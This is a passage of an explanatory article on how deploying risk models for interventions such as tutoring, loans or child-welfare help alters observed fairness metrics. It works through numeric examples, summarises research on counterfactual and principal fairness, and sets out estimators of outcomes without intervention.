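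In this setting, one yes-or-no feature decides who gets treatment. If nobody was treated before and doctors start treating high-risk patients, a fall in the AUC means that the model helped and a rise means that it did harm. If everyone was treated before and doctors use the model to restrict treatment to high-risk patients, the reverse is true. A fall then means that low-risk patients are losing treatment that worked, so their outcomes get worse and become harder to tell apart from those of high-risk patients. A change in the AUC therefore can't show whether the model helped unless we know who was treated beforehand. The rule may not hold for agencies that already treated some people and not others, because the proofs do not cover that case.

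### The general result

Mishler and Dalmasso set out the general result in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*. Take a set of people with the same characteristics, w, and let π(w) be the share of them who get the intervention. Let μ0(w) be their chance of the outcome without it and μ1(w) their chance with it. Then

chance of the observed outcome = (1 − π(w)) × μ0(w) + π(w) × μ1(w).

The observed outcome is therefore a mixture of the untreated and treated outcomes, weighted by the chance of treatment, π. Introducing a model is meant to change π. When π changes, so does the relation between people's characteristics and their outcomes, even if the people are the same. Machine-learning researchers call this concept shift.

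Among the flagged people in group B, the chance of the bad outcome is two-thirds without help and one-sixth with it. If the agency could help only half of them, chosen at random, the positive predictive value would be the average of these two chances, 41.7%. The true positive rate would be 71.4% and the false positive rate 16.3%, both between their values for helping no one and for helping everyone flagged.

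The result needs three assumptions. The characteristics in w must include everything, recorded or not, that affects both who gets the intervention and what happens to them. One person's outcome must not depend on whether someone else gets the intervention. And the population must stay the same, including how people would respond to the intervention. The last assumption is unrealistic over several years, but holding the population fixed shows that the measures can change even when the people stay the same.

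Three consequences follow for the fairness measures:

- Flag rates do not change, because they depend only on people's features. A model with demographic parity before deployment keeps it.
- Predictive values are averages of the mixture over flagged or unflagged people, so each one changes only if the chance of treatment changes for people on its side of the threshold.
- Error rates have outcomes in both the numerator and the denominator, so they can change wherever the help goes. This is why helping unflagged people raised the true positive rate in the table.

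### Two loan simulations

Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate the result with simulated loan applicants. The outcome is whether an applicant becomes a homeowner within a set time, so "positive" means a good outcome here, whereas so far it has meant a bad one. The applicants are split equally by sex into groups 0 and 1. In group 0, 80% have a high income, compared with 60% in group 1. Lenders at first approve 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income ones. Without a loan, their chances of becoming a homeowner are also 80% and 30%. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the chances to about 98% and 81%. The simulations then change only one approval rate in group 1. The paper plots the results as curves, but its parameters are enough to calculate the end points.

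The first model uses only income, in effect predicting that high-income applicants will become homeowners and low-income applicants will not. Its predictive values start out the same for both groups. Lenders then approve more group 1 applicants with negative predictions, as they might under an affirmative action policy. The negative predictive value for group 1 falls as approvals rise, from 55% to 19% if lenders approve all of these applicants, while group 0's stays at 55%. The model's accuracy for group 1 falls from 78% to 64%. Homeownership in group 1 rises from 75% to 89%, overtaking the 84% in group 0. By the criterion of equal predictive values, the model therefore becomes less fair as homeownership in the disadvantaged group rises. This scenario is the closer parallel to early intervention, because the help goes to people who are predicted to do badly.

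The second model gives a positive prediction to a random 31% of applicants. It satisfies equalized odds at the start because its predictions are equally uninformative for both groups. This time, lenders approve more of the group 1 applicants who have a positive prediction. If they approve all of them, the false positive rate for group 1 falls from 31% to 14% and the false negative rate from 69% to 65%, while the rates for group 0 stay the same. Accuracy for group 1 rises from 41% to 46%, because the random predictions gain some predictive power when lenders act on them.

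The simulations prove that the effect can occur, but they do not show how large it usually is. Mishler and Dalmasso chose how far lenders change their decisions and how much a loan helps, and the size of the effect depends on both.

### When risk falls for another reason

Base rates also change for reasons unrelated to the model, and the measures then behave in almost the opposite way. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) imagines a hospital whose model was fair in 2019. By 2023, environmental factors have made the disease more common in one group. Asiaee and Aryan assume that the mix of symptoms among sick people in each group is the same as before, as is the mix among healthy people, and that only the numbers of sick and healthy people change. They prove that the true and false positive rates then stay the same, so equalized odds still holds.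 Flag rates and predictive values generally change, and demographic parity usually fails.

The last row of the table applies this to group B. The share with the bad outcome falls from 20% to 8%, as it does under the successful programme, but the error rates stay at 80% and 10% and the flag rate drops to 15.6%. When the cause of the bad outcome becomes rarer, fewer people have the features that lead to a flag. Under the programme, the 120 people it saves still have those features but now count among the people without the bad outcome. This breaks the assumption that each outcome keeps its usual mix of features.

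This gives an auditor a rough test. If a group's bad outcomes have fallen but its flag rate hasn't, and the threshold is unchanged, an effective intervention is a likely explanation. If the flag rate has fallen and the error rates have held steady, the risk itself has probably fallen. An effective intervention and a fall in risk can happen in the same year, and then the test is inconclusive.

It also means that advice about one kind of change can be wrong for the other. Asiaee and Aryan call equalized odds "an attractive choice" where designers expect base rates to shift. That is sound for their hospital, but if base rates shift because the programme works, equalized odds is likely to stop holding.

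### Does fairness in training rule out fairness in use?

Later papers state Mishler and Dalmasso's result more strongly than they did. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, write that satisfying equal predictive values or equalized odds in training "virtually ensures" a violation after deployment, and then state in symbols that it "entails" one. A year later, *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* replaces "virtually ensures" with "necessitates". Mishler and Dalmasso say that a model which is fair in training "may not" be fair in use, and that it will be unfair if the measures change by different amounts in the two groups.

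The worked example shows that the stronger version is false. If the agency also helps the flagged people in group A, and prevents 120 bad outcomes there too, both groups end up with a true positive rate of 50%, a false positive rate of 21.7% and a positive predictive value of 16.7%. The model therefore still satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, as it did before. Zezulka and Genin are right that these criteria fail because decisions change, but a change in decisions can affect both groups in the same way.

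How often the criteria survive is a separate question, and some algebra helps to answer it. Suppose that nobody got help before, and that the agency now helps flagged people only, harms no one and prevents a share s of their bad outcomes. With p as the base rate before the intervention, the new measures are

new PPV = (1 − s) × PPV

new TPR = (1 − s) × TPR / (1 − s × TPR)

new FPR = (FPR + k) / (1 + k), where k = s × TPR × p / (1 − p).

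The first formula does not contain the base rate, so if two groups start with equal positive predictive values, those values stay equal as long as the help prevents the same share of bad outcomes in each group. The same is true of the true positive rate. But the false positive rate depends on the base rate, p, so equalized odds still holds after a successful intervention only if the groups also started with the same base rate.

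Suppose that 400 people in group A, instead of 200, would have the bad outcome without help, and that the model flags 320 of them and 60 of the other 600. Its true positive rate for group A is then 80% and its false positive rate is 10%, the same as for group B. The agency helps the flagged people in both groups and prevents three-quarters of the bad outcomes among them. Both true positive rates fall to 50%, but the false positive rate rises to 35.7% in group A and 21.7% in group B. The false positive rates differ even though nobody treated the groups differently, because group A had more bad outcomes to prevent and an auditor counts each prevented outcome as a false positive.

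Protected groups usually have different base rates, which is why people worry about fairness criteria. Zezulka and Genin's claim is therefore a good guide to what happens to equalized odds in practice, though it is wrong as a matter of logic. It is a weaker guide for predictive parity, which fails only if the intervention reaches more of one group or works better for it.

A policy can create parity that did not exist before. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) model an employer whose hiring rules affect how much workers invest in their skills. If the employer has enough freedom in setting the rules, it can steer two unequal groups towards the same level of productivity. Once their base rates match, fairness criteria that normally conflict can hold together. The model shows that deployment need not make group fairness worse, but it is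 theoretical and involves people changing their own behaviour over a long period, so it does not show that tutoring or home visits would have the same effect.

Something close to the stronger claim is true for calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. If such a model stays perfectly calibrated, it has therefore not changed outcomes. But this result is about whether scores match outcomes, while fairness criteria compare groups with each other. In the worked example, when the agency helps both groups equally, people with a score of 66.7% end up with a risk of 16.7% in both groups, so the score is far too high by the same amount for each.

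## Choosing a fairness criterion

In the worked example, the model was equally good for both groups, but the agency helped only group B. An audit should be able to separate these two facts. The table applies each candidate criterion to the example. The counterfactual rows use untreated outcomes, which we know here only because the example is invented.

| Criterion | What it compares | Group A (no help) | Group B (flagged people helped) | Result |
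|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Flag rate | 24% | 24% | Met |
| Observed equalized odds | True and false positive rates, from observed outcomes | 80% and 10% | 50% and 21.7% | Not met |
| Observed predictive parity | Positive predictive value, from observed outcomes | 66.7% | 16.7% | Not met |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | True and false positive rates, from untreated outcomes | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | Met |
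| Counterfactual predictive parity | Positive predictive value, from untreated outcomes | 66.7% | 66.7% | Met |
| Outcome gap | Share of all members with the bad outcome | 20% | 8% | 12 points, to A's disadvantage |

Demographic parity protects a group from being flagged at a different rate from another, whatever its members' risk. Equalized odds protects individuals from being treated differently from people in the other group with the same outcome. Predictive parity matters most to the person who acts on a flag, because it lets them interpret the flag the same way for both groups. The outcome gap concerns what finally happens to the group as a whole.

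The two observed criteria wrongly suggest that the model serves group B badly. Their counterfactual versions correctly indicate that the model is not at fault. Only the outcome gap shows that something went wrong for group A.

The counterfactual criteria would also reveal it if an auditor applied them to the help instead of the flag. Among people who would have had the bad outcome without help, the agency helped 80% in group B and nobody in group A. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that researchers are sometimes unclear about whether a criterion applies to predictions or to decisions. An audit of the flags assesses the model and an audit of the help assesses the agency, so a system can pass one and fail the other.

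Evaluators who use untreated outcomes must still choose a fairness criterion. Chouldechova's identity also holds for these outcomes, so counterfactual equalized odds and counterfactual predictive parity conflict whenever the untreated base rates differ. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B would have the bad outcome without help, and the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. The flag is then correct for 84% of the people flagged in group A and 67% of those flagged in group B. Whether unequal error rates or unequal predictive values matter more depends on what the flag leads to.

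### Support and punishment

If a flag leads to punishment, such as detention before trial, it is unfair to people who would not have offended, so the false positive rate matters most. If a flag leads to help, people who needed help but were not flagged lose out, so the measure to compare is the true positive rate (recall).

Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, worked through this choice with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. A unit there wanted to prepare social-service plans for people repeatedly charged with misdemeanours, as an alternative to ordinary sentencing. Each plan took a lot of staff time, so the researchers built a model to identify the 150 people most likely to have a new case or jail booking within six months. At the start of 2017, the model ranked 415,614 people with more than one previous case or booking. Of these, 18,374 (4.4%) had a new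 case or booking within six months, including 109 of the 150 it ranked highest.

A list of 150 people must miss more than 99% of those who return, so the false negative rate is close to 100% in every group, and comparing it across groups is not very informative. Recall is tiny, but the ratios between groups are informative. Recall was 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the group with the highest recall, while the list clearly under-represented Hispanic people.

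Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall by using a separate cut-off score for each racial or ethnic group. With the list still at 150 people, the share of them who returned fell from 72.7% to 70.7%, or three fewer people. The office could instead keep everyone on the original list and add people from the other groups until their recall matched that of the highest group, which would take 218 plans.

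Some scholars think that the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Ricci v. DeStefano* might forbid setting separate cut-offs by race. Others reply that the harm in that case came from withdrawing a benefit already awarded, whereas new cut-offs affect only future decisions.

Equal recall distributes help in proportion to need, but it leaves the ratio between the groups' rates of bad outcomes unchanged. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B would have the bad outcome, and that an agency has 300 places, each of which goes to someone in need and prevents the outcome. With equal recall of 50%, the rates fall to 20% and 10%, so group A's rate is still double group B's. Rodolfa and colleagues also gave the City Attorney's Office the option of making recall proportional to each group's base rate. In this example, recall would be 60% in group A and 30% in group B, and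 the rates would fall to 16% and 14%. The total number of bad outcomes is the same, but a person in need in group B has half the chance of help that a person in need in group A has. No statistic can determine which option is fairer, and Rodolfa and colleagues treat the decision as a policy choice.

The Los Angeles project avoided the measurement problem that affects most early interventions. Staff used a plan only if the person came back, so the predicted event always happened before the person received any help, and the office could calculate recall directly from its records. Rodolfa and colleagues contrast this with job training, where nobody can tell which participants would have found work without it, so recall has to be based on counterfactual outcomes.

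Choosing recall also assumes that the plans help people. If they do not, putting someone on the list needlessly is no longer harmless. The study compares lists on past data and does not test whether the plans reduced reoffending.

### When observed parity implies counterfactual parity

Observed outcomes are much easier to obtain than untreated ones, so it would be convenient if parity on the first guaranteed parity on the second. Coston and colleagues prove when it does, for base rates, predictive parity and equalized odds. The result for base rates is the easiest to follow. A group's observed rate is its untreated rate minus the net share of members for whom treatment prevented the bad outcome:

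P(Y = 1 | A) = P(Y0 = 1 | A) − [P(Y0 = 1, T = 1 | A) − P(Y1 = 1, T = 1 | A)].

Two groups with the same observed rate have the same untreated rate only if the part in square brackets is also the same for both. This is equivalent to what Coston and colleagues call the balance condition for base rates. For predictive parity, the balance must hold separately among flagged and unflagged people. The condition for equalized odds is more complicated because error rates have outcomes in the denominator.

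Balance can occur by coincidence. Treatment might reach 10% of one group and always work, and reach 20% of the other and work half the time, when everyone treated would otherwise have had the bad outcome. Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect such cancellation in practice, so they also give conditions that guarantee balance:

- For base rates, people with the same untreated outcome must get treatment at the same rate in both groups. The joint distribution of treatment and treated outcomes must also be the same in both groups.
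- For predictive parity, the same two conditions must hold among people with the same flag.
- For equalized odds, the groups must have equal base rates, both observed and untreated. People with the same flag and the same untreated outcome must get treatment at the same rate, and the joint distribution of flags, treatment and treated outcomes must be the same in both groups.

These conditions rarely hold. Coston and colleagues cite research suggesting that child-welfare and criminal-justice agencies treat some races more often than others at the same level of risk. An agency that treats equally risky people at the same rate will still break the conditions if treatment works better for one group, as with the tutor who was good only at preparing boys. For predictive parity, group membership would have to be no help in predicting who gets treated once the flag is known, but engineers train models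 to predict outcomes, not treatment. For equalized odds, the groups would need equal base rates, which protected groups often do not have.

Coston and colleagues then tested what happens when a designer enforces observed parity anyway. They used the simulated data described earlier, in which one group got more treatment than the other. They started with a model that had equal counterfactual error rates and applied a standard method that adjusts scores until the observed error rates match. Because the method works with scores instead of flags, the false negative rate here is the average of one minus the score among people with the bad outcome, and the false positive rate is the average score among everyone else.

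| | More-treated group, before | Less-treated group, before | More-treated group, after | Less-treated group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed false negative rate | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Observed false positive rate | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual false negative rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The adjustment closed an observed gap of 0.02 but opened a counterfactual gap of 0.06. The model became worse at recognising people in need in both groups, but more so in the group that was already getting less treatment. Since the treatment was beneficial, the correction made the original unfairness worse. Coston and colleagues similarly found that reweighting the training data to equalise observed base rates pushed the untreated base rates apart.

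The size of these effects depends on the simulation, in which treatment cut the chance of a bad outcome by 90%. The damage should be smaller if the treatment is weaker or access to it is more equal. Coston and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on the Allegheny County records, because base rates and error rates there were already balanced by race.

### Demographic parity and unequal need

Demographic parity avoids these problems because it doesn't use outcomes. Berk and colleagues recommend it for that reason, according to Zezulka and Genin, who object that it makes predictions less accurate, which "may undermine even the most benevolent policies".

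Demographic parity can misdirect help when need differs between groups. Suppose again that 400 people in group A and 200 in group B would have the bad outcome, and that an agency has 600 places and a perfect model. Demographic parity gives each group 300 places, so 100 people in group A go without help they need, while 100 places in group B go to people who would have been fine without it. In a simulation with Swiss unemployment records, Zezulka and Genin found that imposing demographic parity on the risk scores left a larger gender gap in long-term unemployment than using the unadjusted scores.

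Demographic parity is still defensible when the agency can't measure need. If a group looks low-risk because nobody recorded its problems, every criterion based on outcomes will contain the same error, but equal flag rates at least guarantee the group a share of the help. Equal flag rates also make sense when there is good reason to think the groups' true needs are equal. Otherwise, a difference in flag rates is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of unfairness.

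### Counterfactual parity and the outcome gap

Zezulka and Genin accept that the agency's use of the model does not undermine counterfactual parity, as it does observed parity. But they object that counterfactual parity does not test whether a policy reduces inequality. In the worked example, the flags satisfy counterfactual equalized odds whether the agency helps both groups, only group B or nobody, although the outcome gap is 12 points when it helps only group B and zero in the other two cases.

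The outcome gap measures inequality, but it can mislead if used alone. The agency could close the 12-point gap by taking help away from group B, which would return both groups to 20% and benefit no one. A gap can also come from causes outside the agency's control, such as a factory closure that affects one group more. Auditors should report both the rate in each group and the difference, and compare both with what would have happened under another policy. Counterfactual parity is still useful for finding out whether the model contributes to the gap.

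### The cost of enforcing a causal criterion

Counterfactual parity can be measured without requiring a decision rule to satisfy it, and requiring it can lead to worse decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues study a college with limited places whose stakeholders want more of the admitted students to graduate and more of them to come from an under-represented group, though they may weigh these aims differently. The researchers prove that, for all but a mathematically negligible set of possible populations, an admissions policy constrained to satisfy counterfactual predictive parity or counterfactual equalized odds does worse on both aims than some unconstrained policy. Their definitions use the outcome if admitted, but they note that the results extend to versions that use the outcome without the intervention.

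A fairness constraint can reduce both the number of people in need who get help and the share of help that goes to a disadvantaged group. Suppose group A is disadvantaged and has 100 members, each with an 80% risk of the bad outcome, while group B has 400 members, each with a 10% risk. The records contain nothing that distinguishes people within a group. An agency with 100 places can satisfy counterfactual equalized odds only by helping the same fraction of each group, which means 20 people in group A and 80 in group B. On average, 24 of them need the help. Giving all 100 places to group A would reach an average of 80 people in need and give the disadvantaged group five times as many places.

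But that policy would leave about 40 people in group B who need help with no chance of getting it. The theorem is about stakeholders with preferences over totals, so a policy that is worse for every such stakeholder isn't necessarily worse for every person it affects. Someone who believes that people in equal need deserve an equal chance of help could reasonably prefer the constrained policy.

The theorem also proves that the constraint causes some loss, but not that the loss is large. In Los Angeles, where observed and untreated outcomes were the same, equalising recall lost three correct selections out of 109. In the example above, it loses 56 out of 80. Designers should calculate this loss for their own population before they impose the constraint.

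### Principal fairness

Two people with the same untreated outcome may differ in whether help would do them any good. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose comparing people whom the decision would affect in the same way. They sort people into four classes according to both potential outcomes. With tutoring, some pupils would pass only with a tutor, some would fail either way, some would pass either way, and a few might fail only because of the tutor. Principal fairness requires that, within each class, the decision does not depend on the group:

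P(T = 1 | Y0, Y1, A) is the same for every group.

Imai and Jiang illustrate this with a judge who decides whether to detain people before trial. The outcome is a new crime.

| Class | New crime if released? | New crime if detained? | Detained in group A | Detained in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
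| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The judge satisfies principal fairness but not counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in group A (66%) and 160 of 260 in group B (62%). The rates differ because group A has more people in the dangerous class, whom the judge detains most often. The decisions also fail demographic parity and both observed criteria. If detention prevented every crime, only the preventable and safe classes would exist, and principal fairness would be the same as counterfactual equalized odds.

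Nobody knows who belongs to which class, because nobody can observe both potential outcomes for one person. Imai and Jiang's formulas for the detention rate in each class assume that detention never causes anyone to commit a crime. A related paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), uses an experiment to test whether giving judges a risk assessment makes their decisions fairer. It measures fairness by the largest difference between groups in how judges treat people of the same class.

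Principal fairness can also miss unfairness in how an early intervention is designed. If a tutor can prepare only boys, then among students who would fail without tutoring, the boys would pass with it and the girls would still fail. Principal fairness puts these boys and girls in different classes. A school that tutors all of them satisfies the criterion, although no girl benefits. The criterion treats a person's response to help as fixed, when it may depend on how the school designed the help. It is more useful for deciding who should get an established treatment than for judging whether the treatment suits everyone.

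### Does feedback remove the conflict between criteria?

When groups have different base rates, a model that makes both false positives and false negatives cannot satisfy both equalized odds (equal error rates) and predictive parity (equal predictive values). This conflict, which was at the centre of the dispute over COMPAS, is usually presented as permanent. Somerstep and colleagues summarise the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan as showing that no system can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. That summary is slightly too strong, because flags assigned at random, like the random loan predictions in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds whatever the base rates.

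Most authors see little practical use in the exception for equal base rates, because a model normally has no control over them. As described earlier, Somerstep and colleagues show that an employer's hiring policy can equalise base rates, but they also prove that this is not always possible. In their simplest labour market, an employer sets one hiring threshold for each group, and one group starts with lower skills or finds it harder to improve them. Equal error rates then require the same threshold for both groups, but a shared threshold cannot make the groups equally productive. The employer can achieve both only in a richer model, where workers have several skills and some of these don't respond to hiring policy, and must still know in advance how workers will react.

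Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as paying a tax, and an algorithm then tries to identify those who did. "Positive" here means a favourable decision. If r is the benefit of that decision and c is a person's cost of complying, the person complies when

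c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

The authority first adds randomness to its decisions until both groups have the same error rates. It then adjusts r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes, separately for each group until both groups comply at the same rate. Predictive parity follows because the groups now have equal error rates and equal base rates.

The drawback is that the same decision can have different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y would comply without any incentive. Compliance is harder for group Y throughout, so no common reward would equalise the two rates. The authority can raise group Y to 50% by rewarding its members when they receive a favourable decision and giving members of group X no reward.

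In another example, costs vary more widely in the better-off group, and a large enough common reward brings compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, the groups comply equally under common stakes only if the authority penalises compliance, which lowers both rates to 16%. The authority can therefore set equal stakes and meet both statistical criteria without discouraging compliance only if the two groups comply equally under some common reward or no reward.

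The theorems still hold, but these papers treat the base rates as changeable. They disagree mainly in emphasis. Somerstep and colleagues stress that a flexible policymaker can equalise outcomes while treating the groups fairly, whereas Penn and Patty stress that equal statistics may require unequal consequences.

Neither model fits tutoring or home visits well, because in both models people change their behaviour before the algorithm assesses them, whereas early intervention helps people after they are flagged. Suppose that help for flagged people in group A cuts the group's rate of bad outcomes from 40% to 20%, the same rate as in group B, which receives no help. Suppose also that, before any help, the model again has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. The observed base rates are now equal, but the observed true positive rate is 60% in group A and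 80% in group B, and the positive predictive values are 32% and 67%. Equal base rates make it possible to meet both fairness criteria, but here neither is met. An early intervention could remove the conflict only if its benefits lasted long enough for the groups' untreated risks to have converged by the time the agency next assessed them.

### Matching the criterion to the decision

Some decisions belong in more than one row of the table below. A child-welfare investigation can bring a family help but also intrudes on them, so both kinds of error matter. When untreated base rates differ between groups, the agency will have to state which measure takes priority, and should do so before seeing the results.

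| Decision or question | Main comparison between groups | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing out scarce help, such as tutoring | Counterfactual true positive rate, for flags and for help received | Whether the help works in each group |
| Using scarce help to narrow an existing disparity | Recall in proportion to need | Chance of help for a person in need in each group |
| Punishment or close surveillance | Counterfactual false positive rate | Flag rate |
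| Investigation that may help or harm | Counterfactual equalized odds | Predictive values, if base rates differ |
| Giving caseworkers a flag to interpret | Counterfactual predictive parity | What caseworkers do with the flag |
| Allocating a treatment that works for only some people | Principal fairness | Whether the treatment could be redesigned for the others |
| Need that the agency cannot measure | Demographic parity among eligible people | Reasons to think that true need differs |
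| Judging whether a whole policy reduces inequality | Outcome gap | The rate in each group, with and without the policy |

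## Estimating outcomes without the intervention

Most of the comparisons in the table above depend on untreated outcomes, which an agency never sees for the people it helps. It can still estimate them for a group, because an error rate is an average, and people who went without help can show what would have happened, on average, to similar people who got help if they had not received it.

The agency must first define "without the intervention." For a pupil who already has a tutor, it could mean taking the tutor away or adding nothing new. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) makes a similar distinction for medical risk models, separating a patient's risk if untreated from the risk if doctors do nothing, and estimates the two differently. For a child-welfare hotline, the natural baseline is a call that the county does not investigate.

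### Three estimators

Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, with 300 at high risk and 700 at low risk according to their records. Without the intervention, 60% of the high-risk people and 10% of the low-risk people would have a bad outcome, or 180 + 70 = 250 people in each group. The model flags everyone at high risk. In both groups, its counterfactual true positive rate is therefore 180 in 250, or 72%, and its counterfactual false positive rate is 120 in 750, or 16%.

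The agency helps a randomly chosen 20% of the flagged people in group A and 80% of those in group B. This halves their risk. Nobody else gets help.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and helped | 60 people, 18 bad outcomes | 240 people, 72 bad outcomes |
| Flagged but not helped | 240 people, 144 bad outcomes | 60 people, 36 bad outcomes |
| Not flagged | 700 people, 70 bad outcomes | 700 people, 70 bad outcomes |
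| True positive rate, from everyone's observed outcomes | 69.8% | 60.7% |
| True positive rate, from unhelped people only | 67.3% | 34.0% |
| Counterfactual true positive rate | 72% | 72% |

Dropping the people who got help, which Coston and colleagues describe as a standard practice, makes the error worse here because it removes four-fifths of the flagged people in group B and none of the unflagged ones.

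A better method is to predict the missing outcomes by fitting a model to the people who weren't helped and using it to estimate everyone's risk without help. In group B, 36 of the 60 flagged people who weren't helped had the bad outcome, or 60%. Applying that rate to all 300 flagged people gives an estimated 180 bad outcomes without help. The unflagged people add 70 more, so the estimated true positive rate is 180 out of 250, or 72%, which matches the true value.

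Alternatively, the analyst can reweight the unhelped people so that they also represent similar people who got help. If π is the chance of getting help, each unhelped person counts 1 / (1 − π) times. For flagged people in group B, that is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, so the 36 bad outcomes count as 180 and the estimated rate is again 72%.

The two methods agree exactly because this example has only two kinds of people. Real records contain hundreds of characteristics, so the analyst must model the risk or the chance of help, and either model can be wrong. If the analyst mistakenly fitted the risk model to everyone's observed outcomes, the model would predict 36% for flagged people in group B, and the estimated true positive rate would be 60.7%. If the analyst wrongly believed that the agency had helped half of these flagged people, each unhelped person would count only twice, and reweighting would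 give 50.7%.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods, starting from the prediction and using the weights to correct it. For a person with characteristics w, it calculates

φ = μ0(w) + (1 − T) / (1 − π(w)) × (Y − μ0(w)).

Here μ0(w) is the predicted risk without help, π(w) is the estimated chance of getting help, and Y is the observed outcome. T is 1 for people who got help, which makes the second term zero, so their φ is just the prediction. For unhelped people, Y − μ0(w) is the error in the prediction. Dividing it by 1 − π(w) makes it count for similar people who got help as well. The group's measures are then

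TPR = (sum of φ over flagged people) / (sum of φ over everyone)

FPR = (sum of 1 − φ over flagged people) / (sum of 1 − φ over everyone)

PPV = average of φ over flagged people.

Suppose the analyst uses the mistaken prediction of 36% for flagged people in group B. The predictions for all 300 add up to 108. Among the 60 unhelped people, the model predicted 21.6 bad outcomes but 36 happened, a shortfall of 14.4. Multiplying this shortfall by five adds 72, bringing the total to the correct 180. If the prediction is right and the weights are wrong, there is on average no error to correct, and the total is again 180. The estimator is called doubly robust because it works if either of the two models is right.

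If both models are wrong in the ways described, the total is 136.8 and the true positive rate is 66.2%. These figures are closer to the truth than those produced by either mistake alone. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova explain why in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020). The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so when both errors are small, the bias is much smaller than either.

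The value of φ for one person can be below 0 or above 1, so it is not a probability. With the mistaken prediction, an unhelped flagged person in group B has a φ of 3.56 after a bad outcome and −1.44 otherwise. These values average out in large groups, but in small ones they can push an estimated error rate below zero or above 100%. Partly for this reason, Wastvedt and colleagues prefer plain reweighting in medicine. They also argue that the reasons for doctors' decisions are easier to model than the course of a disease. Coston and colleagues favour the doubly robust version because an analyst rarely knows which model is right. They also favour it because it gives valid confidence intervals with flexible machine-learning models, if the analyst fits those models on separate data.

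### What the estimates assume

All three estimators assume that helping one person does not change another person's outcome. If tutored boys explain the material to their friends, the friends' results no longer show what happens without tutoring. Coston and colleagues thought such spillover unlikely between families reported to a hotline, but it is almost certain within a family, so they gave all children in a family the same treatment status.

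The records must also contain every reason for giving help that is related to the untreated outcome. Leaving out a clash with sports practice does not bias the estimates if the clash affects only who gets tutored. But suppose caseworkers choose the flagged people who sound most desperate on the phone and do not record this. If 75% of the helped people in group B would have had the bad outcome, the real true positive rate is 75.5%, yet all three methods give 72%. The doubly robust method does not correct the error because both of its models lack the same information.

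*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares causal estimates with the results of an experiment on a new software feature. Careful methods recovered the feature's effect on general device performance, but no method recovered its effect on the kind of performance the feature targeted. The suspected cause is an unrecorded factor that affects only the second outcome. Without the experiment, an analyst could easily have trusted both estimates.

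Finally, every kind of person must have some chance of going without help. It does not matter that unflagged people never get help, because the aim is to learn what happens without it.

### When every flagged person gets help

Many early-intervention systems break this last assumption by design, because they flag people in order to help them. If the agency helped all 300 flagged people in group B, there would be no unhelped flagged people to reweight. A prediction model would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from unflagged people, and no record could confirm it. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 might have had the bad outcome without help, so the true positive rate could be anything from zero to 81%.

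Helping nearly everyone is almost as bad for the estimate as helping everyone. If the agency helped 99% of the flagged people, three would go without help, and each would count 100 times. The estimated true positive rate would be 74% if two of those three had the bad outcome and 59% if one did.

Analysts often exclude people who were almost certain to get help. Wastvedt and colleagues dropped 19 hospital patients whose estimated chance of treatment was above 70%, and Coston and colleagues reason that a caseworker who already knows what to do does not need a risk score. Excluding a few unusual cases is reasonable, but when every flagged person gets help, this approach would exclude everyone whose flag the audit is meant to check.

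Records from before the programme began may help estimate outcomes without it. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) sets out when a model fitted to such records can predict how people who were treated later would have fared without treatment. If those conditions hold, the model should be well calibrated. A low AUC may only mean that the people are similar, so it is not by itself a warning sign. The main danger is that risk has changed since those records were made, as it would if the school had set a harder exam.

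A lottery is more reliable because the agency knows each person's exact chance of getting help and ensures that some flagged people go without it. In a tie-breaker design, the agency randomises only people close to the threshold. This limits the number of very high-risk people who go without help, but it provides no untreated outcomes for people furthest above the threshold.

Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose a lottery for everyone, in which the chance of help rises with the risk score. It exploits the way that precision depends on p(w), the chance of help. The variance of an estimated average treatment effect includes the terms

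Var(Y1 | w) / p(w) + Var(Y0 | w) / (1 − p(w)),

which become very large only when p(w) is close to 0 or 1. An agency can therefore gain a lot of precision by making help slightly less certain for the people at highest risk.

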